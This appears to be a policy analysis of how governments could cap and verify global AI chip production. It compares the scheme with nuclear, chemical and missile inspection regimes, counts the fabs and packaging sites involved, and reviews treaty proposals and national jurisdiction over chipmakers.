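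Cheating would be hard to detect for a similar reason to the memory case. Unlike CFC-11 emissions, a hidden stock of AI chips can't be detected in the atmosphere, so regulators would have to rely on company records, prices, informants and factory inspections. A fab is much harder to hide than a workshop making CFC-11, but inspectors could still miss extra production inside a fab they already knew about. TSMC, for example, made Huawei's dies on its ordinary production lines.

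How long a cap must last may matter as much as how many firms must comply. The uranium monopoly ended four years after Groves's letter, and Samsung became the largest DRAM maker six years after the 1986 agreement. The large CFC-11 violation began more than 20 years after the Montreal Protocol. If governments wanted to limit AI chips for only two or three years, existing producers that refused to join would be a much greater threat than new producers.

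## How many sites inspectors would watch, compared with arms control

Governments that didn't trust chipmakers' records could send inspectors to the factories. By the count below, about 32 sites make nearly all the world's advanced logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging, while nuclear inspectors cover more than 1,300 sites. Having so few sites would make an inspectorate cheap to run. It would help less with identifying which wafers hold AI dies, and hardly at all with finding chips that firms have already sold.

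### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, which reveal whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment since the last visit.

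The IAEA says it visited over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. In 2023 its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, or about 4.6 days on each, according to an IAEA fact sheet. The agency has more than 275 inspectors, according to an undated brochure, so each probably spends about 52 days a year in the field. IAEA figures from around 2022 list 858 staff, a regular budget of €152 million and €26 million in extra contributions.

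The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency's staff work out the routes by which a country could get material for a bomb, and how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as near-term, and one of five years or more as long-term. The IAEA checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more thoroughly. Chip inspectors could set priorities in the same way. A firm could misuse an existing AI chip line within weeks, but building a new fab would take years, so existing lines would need most of the attention.

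Chemical weapons inspectors have more sites and visit them less often. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and a budget of more than €80 million a year to oversee a convention with 193 member states. Because the last declared stockpiles were gone by July 2023, much of its routine work is now in the chemical industry, where about 5,000 sites are open to inspection. Before the pandemic, it made 241 industry inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, though they visit plants with the most dangerous chemicals far more often.

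Such thin coverage can deter a company from making a banned chemical, because a single sample may expose it. It would work badly for a cap above zero. An inspector who found AI dies at TSMC couldn't tell whether TSMC had exceeded the cap without knowing how many it had made that year, since it would be allowed to make some.

### New START's 18 inspections a year

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors could visit about 35 Russian sites and 17 US sites, and each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. Each country could also watch the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and the two exchanged data on every missile and launcher.

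The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia barred US inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

The IAEA has lost access too. In June its director general told its board that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February (IAEA 2026). The number of sites had little to do with either case. A government can shut inspectors out of two sites as easily as 200, and if most production happens at a few sites, losing access to one hides more of it.

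### Inspectors at the gates of two missile plants

The closest precedent for watching a fab comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk that also made the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so US inspectors needed a way to confirm that only SS-25s were leaving the plant.

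From 1988, up to 30 US inspectors at a time lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched its exits day and night. They could measure and weigh vehicles, and look inside any large enough to hold an SS-20. They could also open eight missile canisters a year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, that had worked on the US Pershing II. INF monitoring ended at both plants in 2001, but US inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under another treaty.

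Inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish between two similar products made in the same factory, only one of which was limited. Inspectors at a modern fab would have to do the same. Monitoring at Votkinsk lasted two decades, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suggests that rivals can tolerate it for a long time.

Unlike an SS-20 missile, which needed a very large vehicle, an AI die is about three centimetres across. Fabs move wafers in sealed plastic pods that hold 25 each. If each wafer has 60 dies and 70 percent of them work, one pod contains about 1,000 good dies, and a person can lift it. Inspectors at the gate of a fab would therefore have to check every van and perhaps every bag.

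| Agreement | States | Sites open to inspection | Inspections | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 191 | Over 1,300 | Nearly 3,000 in 2025 | 858 staff, €178 million (around 2022) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | About 5,000 in industry | 241 a year in industry before the pandemic | About 500 staff, over €80 million |
| New START (expired 2026) | 2 | About 52 | Up to 18 a year by each country | Each country's own inspectors |
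| INF gate monitoring (ended 2001) | 2 at signing | 2 | Continuous | Up to 30 inspectors at each plant |

### The sites that make AI chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that new AI chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to "dozens" of highly advanced fabs. Scher worked on both papers, and both cite the same earlier study for the concentration of chip production.

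The table lists the main sites in late 2026. All of a company's buildings in one place count as one site, even if they do two kinds of work. The exception is Tainan, where TSMC's packaging plants count separately from its logic fabs.

| Step | Sites outside China | Sites in China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC: Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung, Phoenix. Samsung: Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek, Taylor. Intel: Hillsboro, Chandler, Leixlip | SMIC: Shanghai | 11 |
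| HBM | SK Hynix: Icheon, Cheongju. Samsung: Cheonan (plus memory dies from Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek). Micron: Hiroshima, Taichung, Singapore | CXMT: Hefei. XMC: Wuhan | 8 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi, Tainan. Intel: Rio Rancho, Penang. ASE/SPIL: Kaohsiung, Taichung. Amkor: Incheon (plus Samsung's Cheonan) | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian: one main site each | 13 |

The claim of fewer than 20 sites is therefore true for logic by a wide margin, but not for all three steps together, which take about 32 sites. "Dozens" is also right if it means buildings, because TSMC's Tainan fab alone consists of about eight factories built in stages. Which count matters depends on whether inspectors would stand at the gates of each site or follow wafers through the production lines in each building.

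The list could be off by several sites. Companies don't always disclose which lines make which products, and the Chinese entries are the least certain, since SMIC or Huawei's other partners may run advanced lines elsewhere. Extending the cap to 7-nanometre chips would add at least TSMC's older fab in Taichung to the list. To stop firms from converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, inspectors would also have to watch several more memory fabs.

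The number of sites is also growing. Rapidus in Chitose, SK Hynix in Yongin and Indiana, Micron in Boise and Amkor in Arizona all plan to open plants by about 2028. That would bring the total to 37, still fewer than New START's 52.

The 32 sites are in only eight places: Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and Ireland. Taiwan has the most sites, and inspectors could be allowed in even though it belongs to few international organisations. The IAEA lists a safeguards agreement with Taiwan alongside its agreements with 191 states.

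### How many inspectors the sites would need

IAEA effort per site gives a very low estimate (author's calculation):

14,302 days / 1,300 sites = 11 days per site a year

11 days × 32 sites = 352 days a year

352 days / 52 days per inspector = about 7 inspectors

Seven people would be too few to police a cap. The IAEA's average includes many places with small amounts of nuclear material, and most nuclear material stays in place for long periods, so inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Fabs, however, move their product constantly. By Epoch AI's estimate, TSMC alone shipped about 10,600 advanced wafers a day in late 2025, or more than 400 full pods.

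A better estimate starts from the posts that would need staff around the clock. Suppose each site needed one inspector at the gate, one following the production records and one checking wafers or packages. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them, so each post would need about 5.2 people and each site about 15.5.

| Basis | Inspectors per site | 11 logic sites | All 32 sites |
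|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA average | 0.2 | 2 | 7 |
| Three posts, day and night | 15.5 | 170 | 495 |
| Votkinsk limit of 30 on site at a time | 30 | 330 | 960 |

The last row doesn't include relief staff, so a full Votkinsk-style presence at every site would need well over 1,000 people. The number of posts per site is a guess. A large site such as Tainan would need more than three, and fewer could be enough for a small packaging plant.

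A chip inspectorate with 495 inspectors would employ around 1,500 people if it had the IAEA's ratio of about three staff to each inspector. At the IAEA's average of roughly €207,000 per employee, it would cost about €320 million a year. That is nearly twice the IAEA's safeguards budget, but well under 1 percent of what the four largest US designers spent on chip components in 2025.

Recruiting inspectors would probably be harder than funding them. Few people outside the chip companies understand an advanced fab well enough to notice when its records are false, and many of those who do would be inspecting a former employer. The IAEA could not easily lend staff either. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and continuing budget constraints.

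### Telling AI dies from other dies

TSMC makes phone processors and AI dies in the same buildings and often on the same machines. This wouldn't matter under a complete halt to advanced production, because any activity would be a breach. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for confirming a fab shutdown as ready, since satellite images and electricity use would show it. They rate fab inspections and surveillance only as medium, meaning these would still take significant work to put into practice.

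This advantage applies only if phone and PC chips stop as well. If a fab stopped making AI dies but kept making phone processors, its lights would stay on and its power use might barely change. A halt limited to AI chips would therefore need inspectors inside the fab, much as a quota would.

Die size is the easiest sign to check. The logic die in Nvidia's H100 covers 814 square millimetres, while a high-end phone processor covers roughly 100. Anyone can see the difference on a finished wafer without knowing anything about the circuits. But the die in Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card covers about 750 square millimetres, so size alone can't separate AI chips from gaming chips. Designers can also split the computing among smaller dies, which Huawei has begun doing to improve yield.

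Photomasks would be more reliable. A fab can't print a design without its set of masks, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. Inspectors could register each set, record whether the design counted towards the cap, and put seals or cameras on the fab's mask stores. They would then only need to know how many wafers each set had printed. The designer could still misdescribe the chip at registration, so someone would have to examine the design or test finished samples.

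Inspectors at the 13 packaging sites and Samsung's Cheonan plant could also directly count packages that contain logic dies and stacks of HBM. Those dies are almost certainly for AI or scientific computing, whatever the designer called them. The inspectors would miss chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging, such as Groq's, so a cap would still need inspectors at the logic fabs.

Small diversions would be hard to detect among so many wafers. If governments capped output at 30 million H100-equivalents, a diversion of a tenth of that would be 3 million. Making that many dies like the H100's, at 42 good dies per wafer, would take about 71,000 wafers, or less than 2 percent of what TSMC ships in a year at 3 and 5 nanometres. Inspectors would have to account for TSMC's advanced wafers to within 2 percent to be sure of catching a breach that size.

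### Counting the dies that work

Inspectors who know how many AI wafers a fab has printed still don't know exactly how many AI chips it can deliver, because some dies fail and only the fab and its customer know how many. A firm could exceed its quota by reporting a lower yield than it had and selling the unreported chips.

Suppose a fab prints 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, for 60,000 dies. If 75 percent work but the fab reports 65 percent, it declares 39,000 of its 45,000 good dies and can secretly sell the other 6,000. Its true output is then about 15 percent higher than it declared, which could break a cap that tolerated a 10 percent excess, even though the fab reported every wafer honestly.

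The IAEA deals with a similar problem at plants that process uranium or plutonium. Its inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what remains, then ask whether any gap is too large to be a measurement error. The equivalent for chips would be:

missing dies = dies printed − dies scrapped − dies packaged − dies in stock

Chips are easier to account for than a liquid or powder, because inspectors can count dies exactly but can only measure the other two. In the example, the fab claims to have scrapped 21,000 dies, but 6,000 of them are good. If it has taken the good ones away, inspectors will find only 15,000 dies in the scrap. If it has left them there to collect later, 29 percent of the scrapped dies will work, and inspectors who test ten at random will have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

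This depends on keeping all the scrap until someone has counted it, watching its destruction, and agreeing on a definition of a bad die. Nvidia ships the H100 with some of its processing units switched off so that it can sell dies with small defects. A die that fails the standard for one product may be good enough for a cheaper one. Inspectors would need a rule that any die able to do a stated amount of computing counts as good, and a tester they trusted to apply it.

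Packaged chips are simpler to count. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia will make about 6 million AI chips in 2026, or roughly 16,000 a day. A scanner at the end of each packaging line could read every chip's serial number. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheat, so cameras would have to confirm that the scanner missed no chips.

### Protecting trade secrets

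An inspector who could verify all this would also learn much of what TSMC hides from its competitors. Yields reveal how good its process is, production records reveal who its customers are and how much they buy, and the order and settings of the machines are the core of its business. Governments would worry too. The United States has spent years keeping this knowledge from China, and under a cap, Chinese inspectors in Tainan or Phoenix could learn some of it.

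Arms control treaties have protected comparable secrets by limiting what inspectors can see. Under New START, the host country could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them but not study their shape. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host shroud equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one member demands of another. No member has demanded one, so nobody knows how well the convention's protections would work in a real dispute.

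Such limits can take years to negotiate. The INF Treaty let US inspectors X-ray part of each missile at Votkinsk, but in March 1990 the Soviets sent out several missiles unscanned because the two countries still disagreed about how to use the machine. They resolved the dispute soon afterwards. Negotiators would have to settle many more questions of this kind for a fab, because its secrets are found throughout the production line.

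Counting pods, measuring dies and weighing scrap reveal little about how a process works, while comparing the yield of each product reveals a lot. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine chip designs under strict information security. They expect that governments could set up fab inspections in under a year, but they assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they call their estimates preliminary. With ordinary political will, negotiations over secrecy alone could take more than a year.

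### Finding secret fabs

Even perfect inspections of known fabs would miss chips made in a hidden one. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a fab that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and this will probably remain true for the next few years. Scher and Thiergart also think that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could prevent covert production for years, though they worry that highly capable AI might help someone find another way to make chips.

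An advanced fab would be hard to hide. It can use 100 megawatts or more of electricity, about ten times as much as the smallest data centres that satellites can reliably identify. It takes years to build and employs thousands of people. It also needs EUV machines, and their manufacturer, ASML, knows where each one is. Only hundreds to thousands of experts worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and intelligence agencies could watch for a group of them changing jobs at once.

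But large projects sometimes stay secret for a while. China's EUV prototype was complete in early 2025, but Reuters didn't reveal it until that December. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner. Iran worked on its underground enrichment plant at Fordow for several years before the United States, Britain and France exposed it in 2009.

Secret production at a known fab would be more likely than a secret fab. China has many fabs that openly make older chips, and some have the DUV machines that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre process. One of these fabs could hide a small AI chip line within its legitimate business. The site would look the same from above, and its electricity use would look normal. To rule this out, inspectors would need the right to visit fabs that had declared no AI production, which would make the list of sites in China much longer than six.

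The IAEA's record shows how hard it is to prove that nothing is hidden. The agency reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 but could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 that had granted it wider access, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. Chip inspectors would have far fewer countries to assess, since most have neither an advanced fab nor the means to build one. The hardest case would be China, which has the strongest reasons to build hidden capacity and the most skill to do it.

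### Chips already in data centres

A production cap doesn't limit the chips that firms have already sold, but governments that want to control AI may need to know where those chips are. The small number of chipmakers makes only part of that task easier. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had located facilities housing 15 percent of 20.2 million AI chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could find more.

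Sales records account for more of the chips. Epoch AI used them to trace 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in, and companies with many data centres can move chips between them.

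Satellites can find the largest data centres. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

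Most of these hold few or no AI chips, but inspectors would have to establish which ones do. The larger group alone could rival the IAEA's 1,300 sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose moving AI chips into a small number of monitored data centres, whoever owns them. Countries would declare their chips, and inspectors would look for a random sample of them.

Sampling makes this last step surprisingly cheap. If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they notice is:

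chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips declared at a data centre are missing, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95 percent chance of noticing. If 1 percent are missing, they need to check 299 for the same chance. These numbers are nearly the same whether the data centre holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. But this method can't find chips that nobody declared.

### What a short list of sites saves

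There are so few fabs and packaging plants that governments could watch every one continuously, which the IAEA and the OPCW can't afford to do at every site they inspect. Governments would need to negotiate access with eight host countries instead of nearly 200. They could also track new chips from the packaging line onwards, so the number of chips with no known owner would at least stop growing.

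The work inside each fab depends on how many wafers and designs pass through it, and concentrating production at fewer sites doesn't reduce either number. If TSMC took over all of Samsung's and Intel's advanced production, inspectors would have six fewer logic sites to visit but just as many dies to classify and count. They would also lose sight of more production if Taiwan's government or a war kept them out of the remaining sites. The search for hidden production depends mainly on how much of a country inspectors may enter, and having few declared sites doesn't give them the right to visit undeclared ones.

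## Treaty proposals and the governments that could bind the firms

Inspectors can enter a fab only if a government lets them in, and chipmakers are unlikely to cap their output unless a government makes them. Some of the agreements researchers have drafted would require governments to do both. Most would use the small number of suppliers to keep track of AI chips, but few would limit how many chips the suppliers make.

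### Article VI of the 2025 draft agreement

One of the most detailed draft treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. The draft bans large training runs and requires countries to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored data centre.

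Under Article VI, inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to those data centres. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of logic dies and HBM, then continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and his colleagues also suggest tracking key inputs such as EUV machines.

The proposed agreement would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could monitor them, because of the large benefits expected from using the chips for permitted kinds of AI. A factory without adequate monitoring would have to stop until the agreement's technical body approved its arrangements. If monitoring or anti-smuggling efforts proved unworkable, the fallback would be to ban all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to confirm that factories were making only other products.

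Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but any sale of AI chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council. The stated reason for the stricter rule is that chips are useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, equipped a fab and then left could make chips for many years. Non-members would normally get neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them, and they would need permission to buy other advanced chips.

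A production cap appears only in the article's last paragraph, under which the council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The cap is meant to stop a member from building enough capacity to quit the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. The limits should leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly.

Such a cap could still be far below current output. If chips last five years, replacing a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity each year would take about a third of current output, because most of that capacity is less than a year old (author's calculation). China's present output, which is 4 or 5 percent of world production, would equal 12 to 15 percent of the cap, so Chinese chipmakers would have to comply too.

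The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore block a cap, in which case monitored production would continue without one.

### Two of eight proposals

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares the policies in eight proposals. It excludes proposals without detailed enforcement or verification measures. Only two of the eight would cap chip production, including the MIRI draft, while six would track it. Four of the eight deal only with verification, so caps appear in half of the proposals for complete agreements.

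The text of the MIRI draft only partly supports this classification, because the council could cap production but would not have to. Of the two proposals, only the one Koopmanschap co-wrote makes a cap one of its main measures. That proposal also calls for physical audits and random inspections of chip factories, but the comparison lists neither proposal as including fab inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete halt to production as a last resort if tracking fails. They consider it feasible because so few firms supply packaging, HBM, EUV machines and advanced logic, and they expect production to stay concentrated in the coming years.

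Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence in controlling fabs depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. If developers learn to build it with less computing power, smaller and simpler fabs could make enough chips, and those fabs would be easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres would become a problem first, because they are smaller than fabs.

These judgements cover only technical feasibility. They do not address legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which, according to the paper, "may bind earlier than technical limits".

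### Quotas modelled on drug production

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) put more weight on a cap in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*. They suggest that producers such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan agree on quotas and divide them among their own manufacturers. A treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance" would coordinate the quotas, and governments could adjust them as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

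A company would need a licence to make more than a set number of powerful chips. It would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipping data. A company that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence or lose access to lithography machines and design software. The last penalty would rely on toolmakers such as ASML to help enforce the limit on chipmakers.

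The main precedent is the quota system of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which limits annual production of controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use. This shows that a regulator can limit a product's output without banning it. But the agency has legal authority over every manufacturer it supervises, and it can base its estimates on medical need. Nobody has a comparable way to work out how many AI chips the world needs, so a chip quota would depend on a political judgement about risk.

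Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite the oil producers' organisation OPEC and a 1933 US law that paid farmers to grow less. OPEC is closer to the proposed alliance, because its members are governments that have to agree with each other. The farm payments suggest that compensating companies for lost sales could reduce their opposition. TSMC, for example, might need compensation for idle CoWoS packaging lines.

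China is missing from the list of quota-setting countries, which would be a serious gap if the cap were low or lasted many years.

### Barnett's case for keeping suppliers few

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that governments should keep chipmaking concentrated even if they don't want to restrict AI yet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make restraining AI later harder or impossible. One is that chip production spreads until governments can no longer track it, which he thinks would be hard to reverse.

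He calls today's concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" because inspectors have fewer factories to monitor and can trace new chips from a limited number of sources. He recommends export controls that, at a minimum, let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with future inspections.

This policy would keep a cap possible and be less burdensome than imposing one now. But it would require exporters to guess which governments will cooperate years later, and require the others to keep depending on foreign chips. Barnett also considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips already sold, so finding those chips is a greater risk to his plan than its reliance on a few suppliers.

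### Who has legal power over the firms

A government can give orders to companies based in its territory and to foreign companies' factories there. The table covers the main firms and plants discussed so far.

| Government | Firms based there | Relevant foreign-owned plants |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, ASE/SPIL | Micron (HBM) |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | Amkor (packaging) |
| United States | Intel, Micron, Amkor, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, the largest chip designers | TSMC and Samsung (logic) |
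| Netherlands | ASML | None of the chip plants counted |
| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | None of the chip plants counted |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Screen, Lasertec, Ajinomoto, Nittobo | Micron (HBM) |
| China | SMIC, CXMT, XMC, Huawei | None of the chip plants counted |

Ireland, Malaysia and Singapore also host plants owned by Intel or Micron. The three governments could refuse to admit inspectors, but the United States could still give orders to the parent companies.

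A proposal in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, would create a new export control group for chipmaking equipment. It would be modeled on CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War. Its members would be the six governments in the table other than China's, which are few enough to negotiate quickly. But the group would exist to keep equipment from China, so it would be a poor starting point for a cap that China also had to obey.

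A larger group already exists in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies for AI. Its declaration is not binding. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* lists 14 signatories as of April 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan supports the initiative and has taken part in its meetings, but Tom's Hardware reported that it had not signed. The members joined to make chip supplies more secure, whereas a cap would deliberately make chips scarcer.

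### How US rules reach foreign firms

US export controls can apply to products that no American company makes or sells. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made items that depend on US software, technology or components. It used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei.

The MATCH Act, the bill that would restrict ASML's business in China, would extend this power if allies did not match US controls in time. The bill covers every plant run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

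The Dutch government objects to the method as well as the cost. Its foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The Netherlands itself restricted some DUV exports in 2023, so it may accept a limit it helps negotiate more readily than one the United States imposes.

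The Foreign Direct Product Rule would also need changes before it could support a cap, because it controls only where products go. The United States could require a licence for every AI chip leaving Taiwan or South Korea and issue only a fixed number. That would not cover chips that American factories make for American buyers, so Congress would probably have to limit those with a separate law.

US power over foreign firms depends partly on their governments' cooperation. The MIT Center for International Studies points out that the supply chain for advanced AI runs through allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If those governments helped their companies replace American parts, the United States would gradually lose its power over those companies.

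### How few governments could impose a cap

A cap on logic dies would have to bind TSMC, Samsung and Intel to stop about 96 percent of world output, so Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would all have to act. A cap on HBM could stop the same share with action by only South Korea and the United States, where SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are based. If China joined, either cap would cover nearly all output.

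Capping HBM sales would avoid giving Taiwan's government a veto. If memory makers sold only enough HBM for a fixed number of chips, TSMC could not exceed that number, whether or not it agreed with the policy. But designers could switch to chips without HBM, and TSMC could make the dies for them. A lasting cap would therefore need Taiwan's cooperation or US pressure on TSMC.

Taiwan's cooperation would be especially hard to arrange under the MIRI draft. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would be one of two governments deciding on limits for TSMC. The Stimson Center describes Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives the United States a strong interest in defending the island. Taiwan's leaders would have good reason to worry about giving China any authority over that industry.

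Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could solve the legal problem of Taiwan's status, but it would not settle who sets TSMC's quota. TSMC also matters far more to Taiwan's economy than its nuclear facilities do.

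### Does every important country get a veto?

One government's refusal to join would not necessarily ruin a cap, even with so few producers. A country needs logic dies, memory and packaging to keep making AI chips, and few countries have enough of all three. The table shows estimates of what each country's firms could make if firms elsewhere refused to supply them (author's calculation). The percentages are shares of current AI chip output outside China, based on the same assumptions as the minimum sets.

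| Government that refuses | Dies available | HBM available | Packaging available | HBM chips its firms could finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Over 100% | 0% | About 93% | 0% |
| South Korea | 15% | 83% | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| United States | 15% | 18% | 5% | 5% |

By this estimate, if a cap allowed hold-outs a tenth of current output, none of the three could immediately exceed it. South Korea could reach about 15 percent of current output if Samsung built enough packaging lines, and its supply of logic dies would then be the limit. The United States could also use the packaging plants that TSMC's competitors are expanding.

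If two governments refused to join, the cap would be much weaker than if only one did. Taiwan and South Korea together could make about 83 percent of current output. South Korea could also supply memory to China, which has spare logic capacity, and SMIC's existing lines might then support about 5 million H100-equivalents a year, or 17 percent of current world output.

The other governments might still be unwilling to cut off a country that refused. Cutting off Taiwan's supply of HBM would stop most AI chip production, including production for the governments enforcing the cap. A cap is hard to imagine if the United States opposes it, because it could retaliate by withholding chipmaking tools and design software. China's refusal would do little immediate damage to the cap, but it could persuade the United States not to join. Barnett expects an agreement to start with these two countries, each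 bringing in its allies, and warns that this would be harder if more countries belonged to neither camp.

### Scarcity and second sources

Any country outside a cap could profit from the shortage. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that memory prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when no government was limiting production. A memory maker that ignored a cap could probably charge even more, as Korean companies did when Japan cut DRAM output in the 1980s.

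*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counters that once most suppliers belong to an agreement, countries that want advanced chips have a reason to join even if they opposed it at first. The supply of chips should also be easier to control than the supply of nuclear technology, because each item on one list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking have only one. The paper acknowledges that such an agreement would encourage smuggling and independent supply chains.

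The offer of chips appeals most to countries that can't make their own. South Korea and China would give up more, and a cap would leave fewer chips to offer them in return. According to the paper, advanced chips are also hard to stockpile. That may be true over several years, but Huawei bought perhaps a year's supply of HBM before the export controls took effect.

Governments are already paying for new factories so that they depend less on foreign suppliers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65 percent of the market. Barnett considers this concentration useful, but a government that relies on the dominant region may see it as a danger. Germany is supporting a TSMC fab in Dresden with about €5 billion, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Asia Times reported that about 20 more companies were considering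 investments in Japan's Rapidus.

Most of these projects would not make a cap much harder to negotiate. The Dresden fab belongs to TSMC and will make older types of chips. TSMC's Phoenix fab makes advanced logic, but it does not add a company. Rapidus would add a company, but it is Japanese, and negotiators would probably want to include Japan's government anyway because of the country's toolmakers. A successful new chipmaker in a country outside the negotiations would be a bigger obstacle, since it would add both a firm and a government.

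Barnett's proposal to restrict equipment would make that less likely, but it could also give countries that can't buy tools more reason to develop their own. ASML makes the same argument in its warning about the MATCH Act. The company earns money from sales to China, but the Chinese EUV project suggests that the argument has some merit.

### Power over everyone else

A cap would give a few governments considerable influence over countries that have no say in it. *Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on supply-chain chokepoints, describes how states with central positions in an economic network can deny rivals access to it and gather information from what passes through it. Under a cap, the governments that set quotas could deny chips to rivals, and their inspectors would collect much of this information.

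Companies could also gain power from a cap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that firms can choose who gets scarce capacity, set the terms or refuse to serve some countries. If governments limited TSMC's output but let it choose its customers, TSMC would have more influence over which companies could develop AI. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), a study of experts' views on the semiconductor industry, warns that societies without access to chips are effectively shut out of shaping AI.

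Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose, but argue that without it, a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To reduce the risk of abuse, they propose limiting officials' authority, sharing control among countries and making decisions more transparent.

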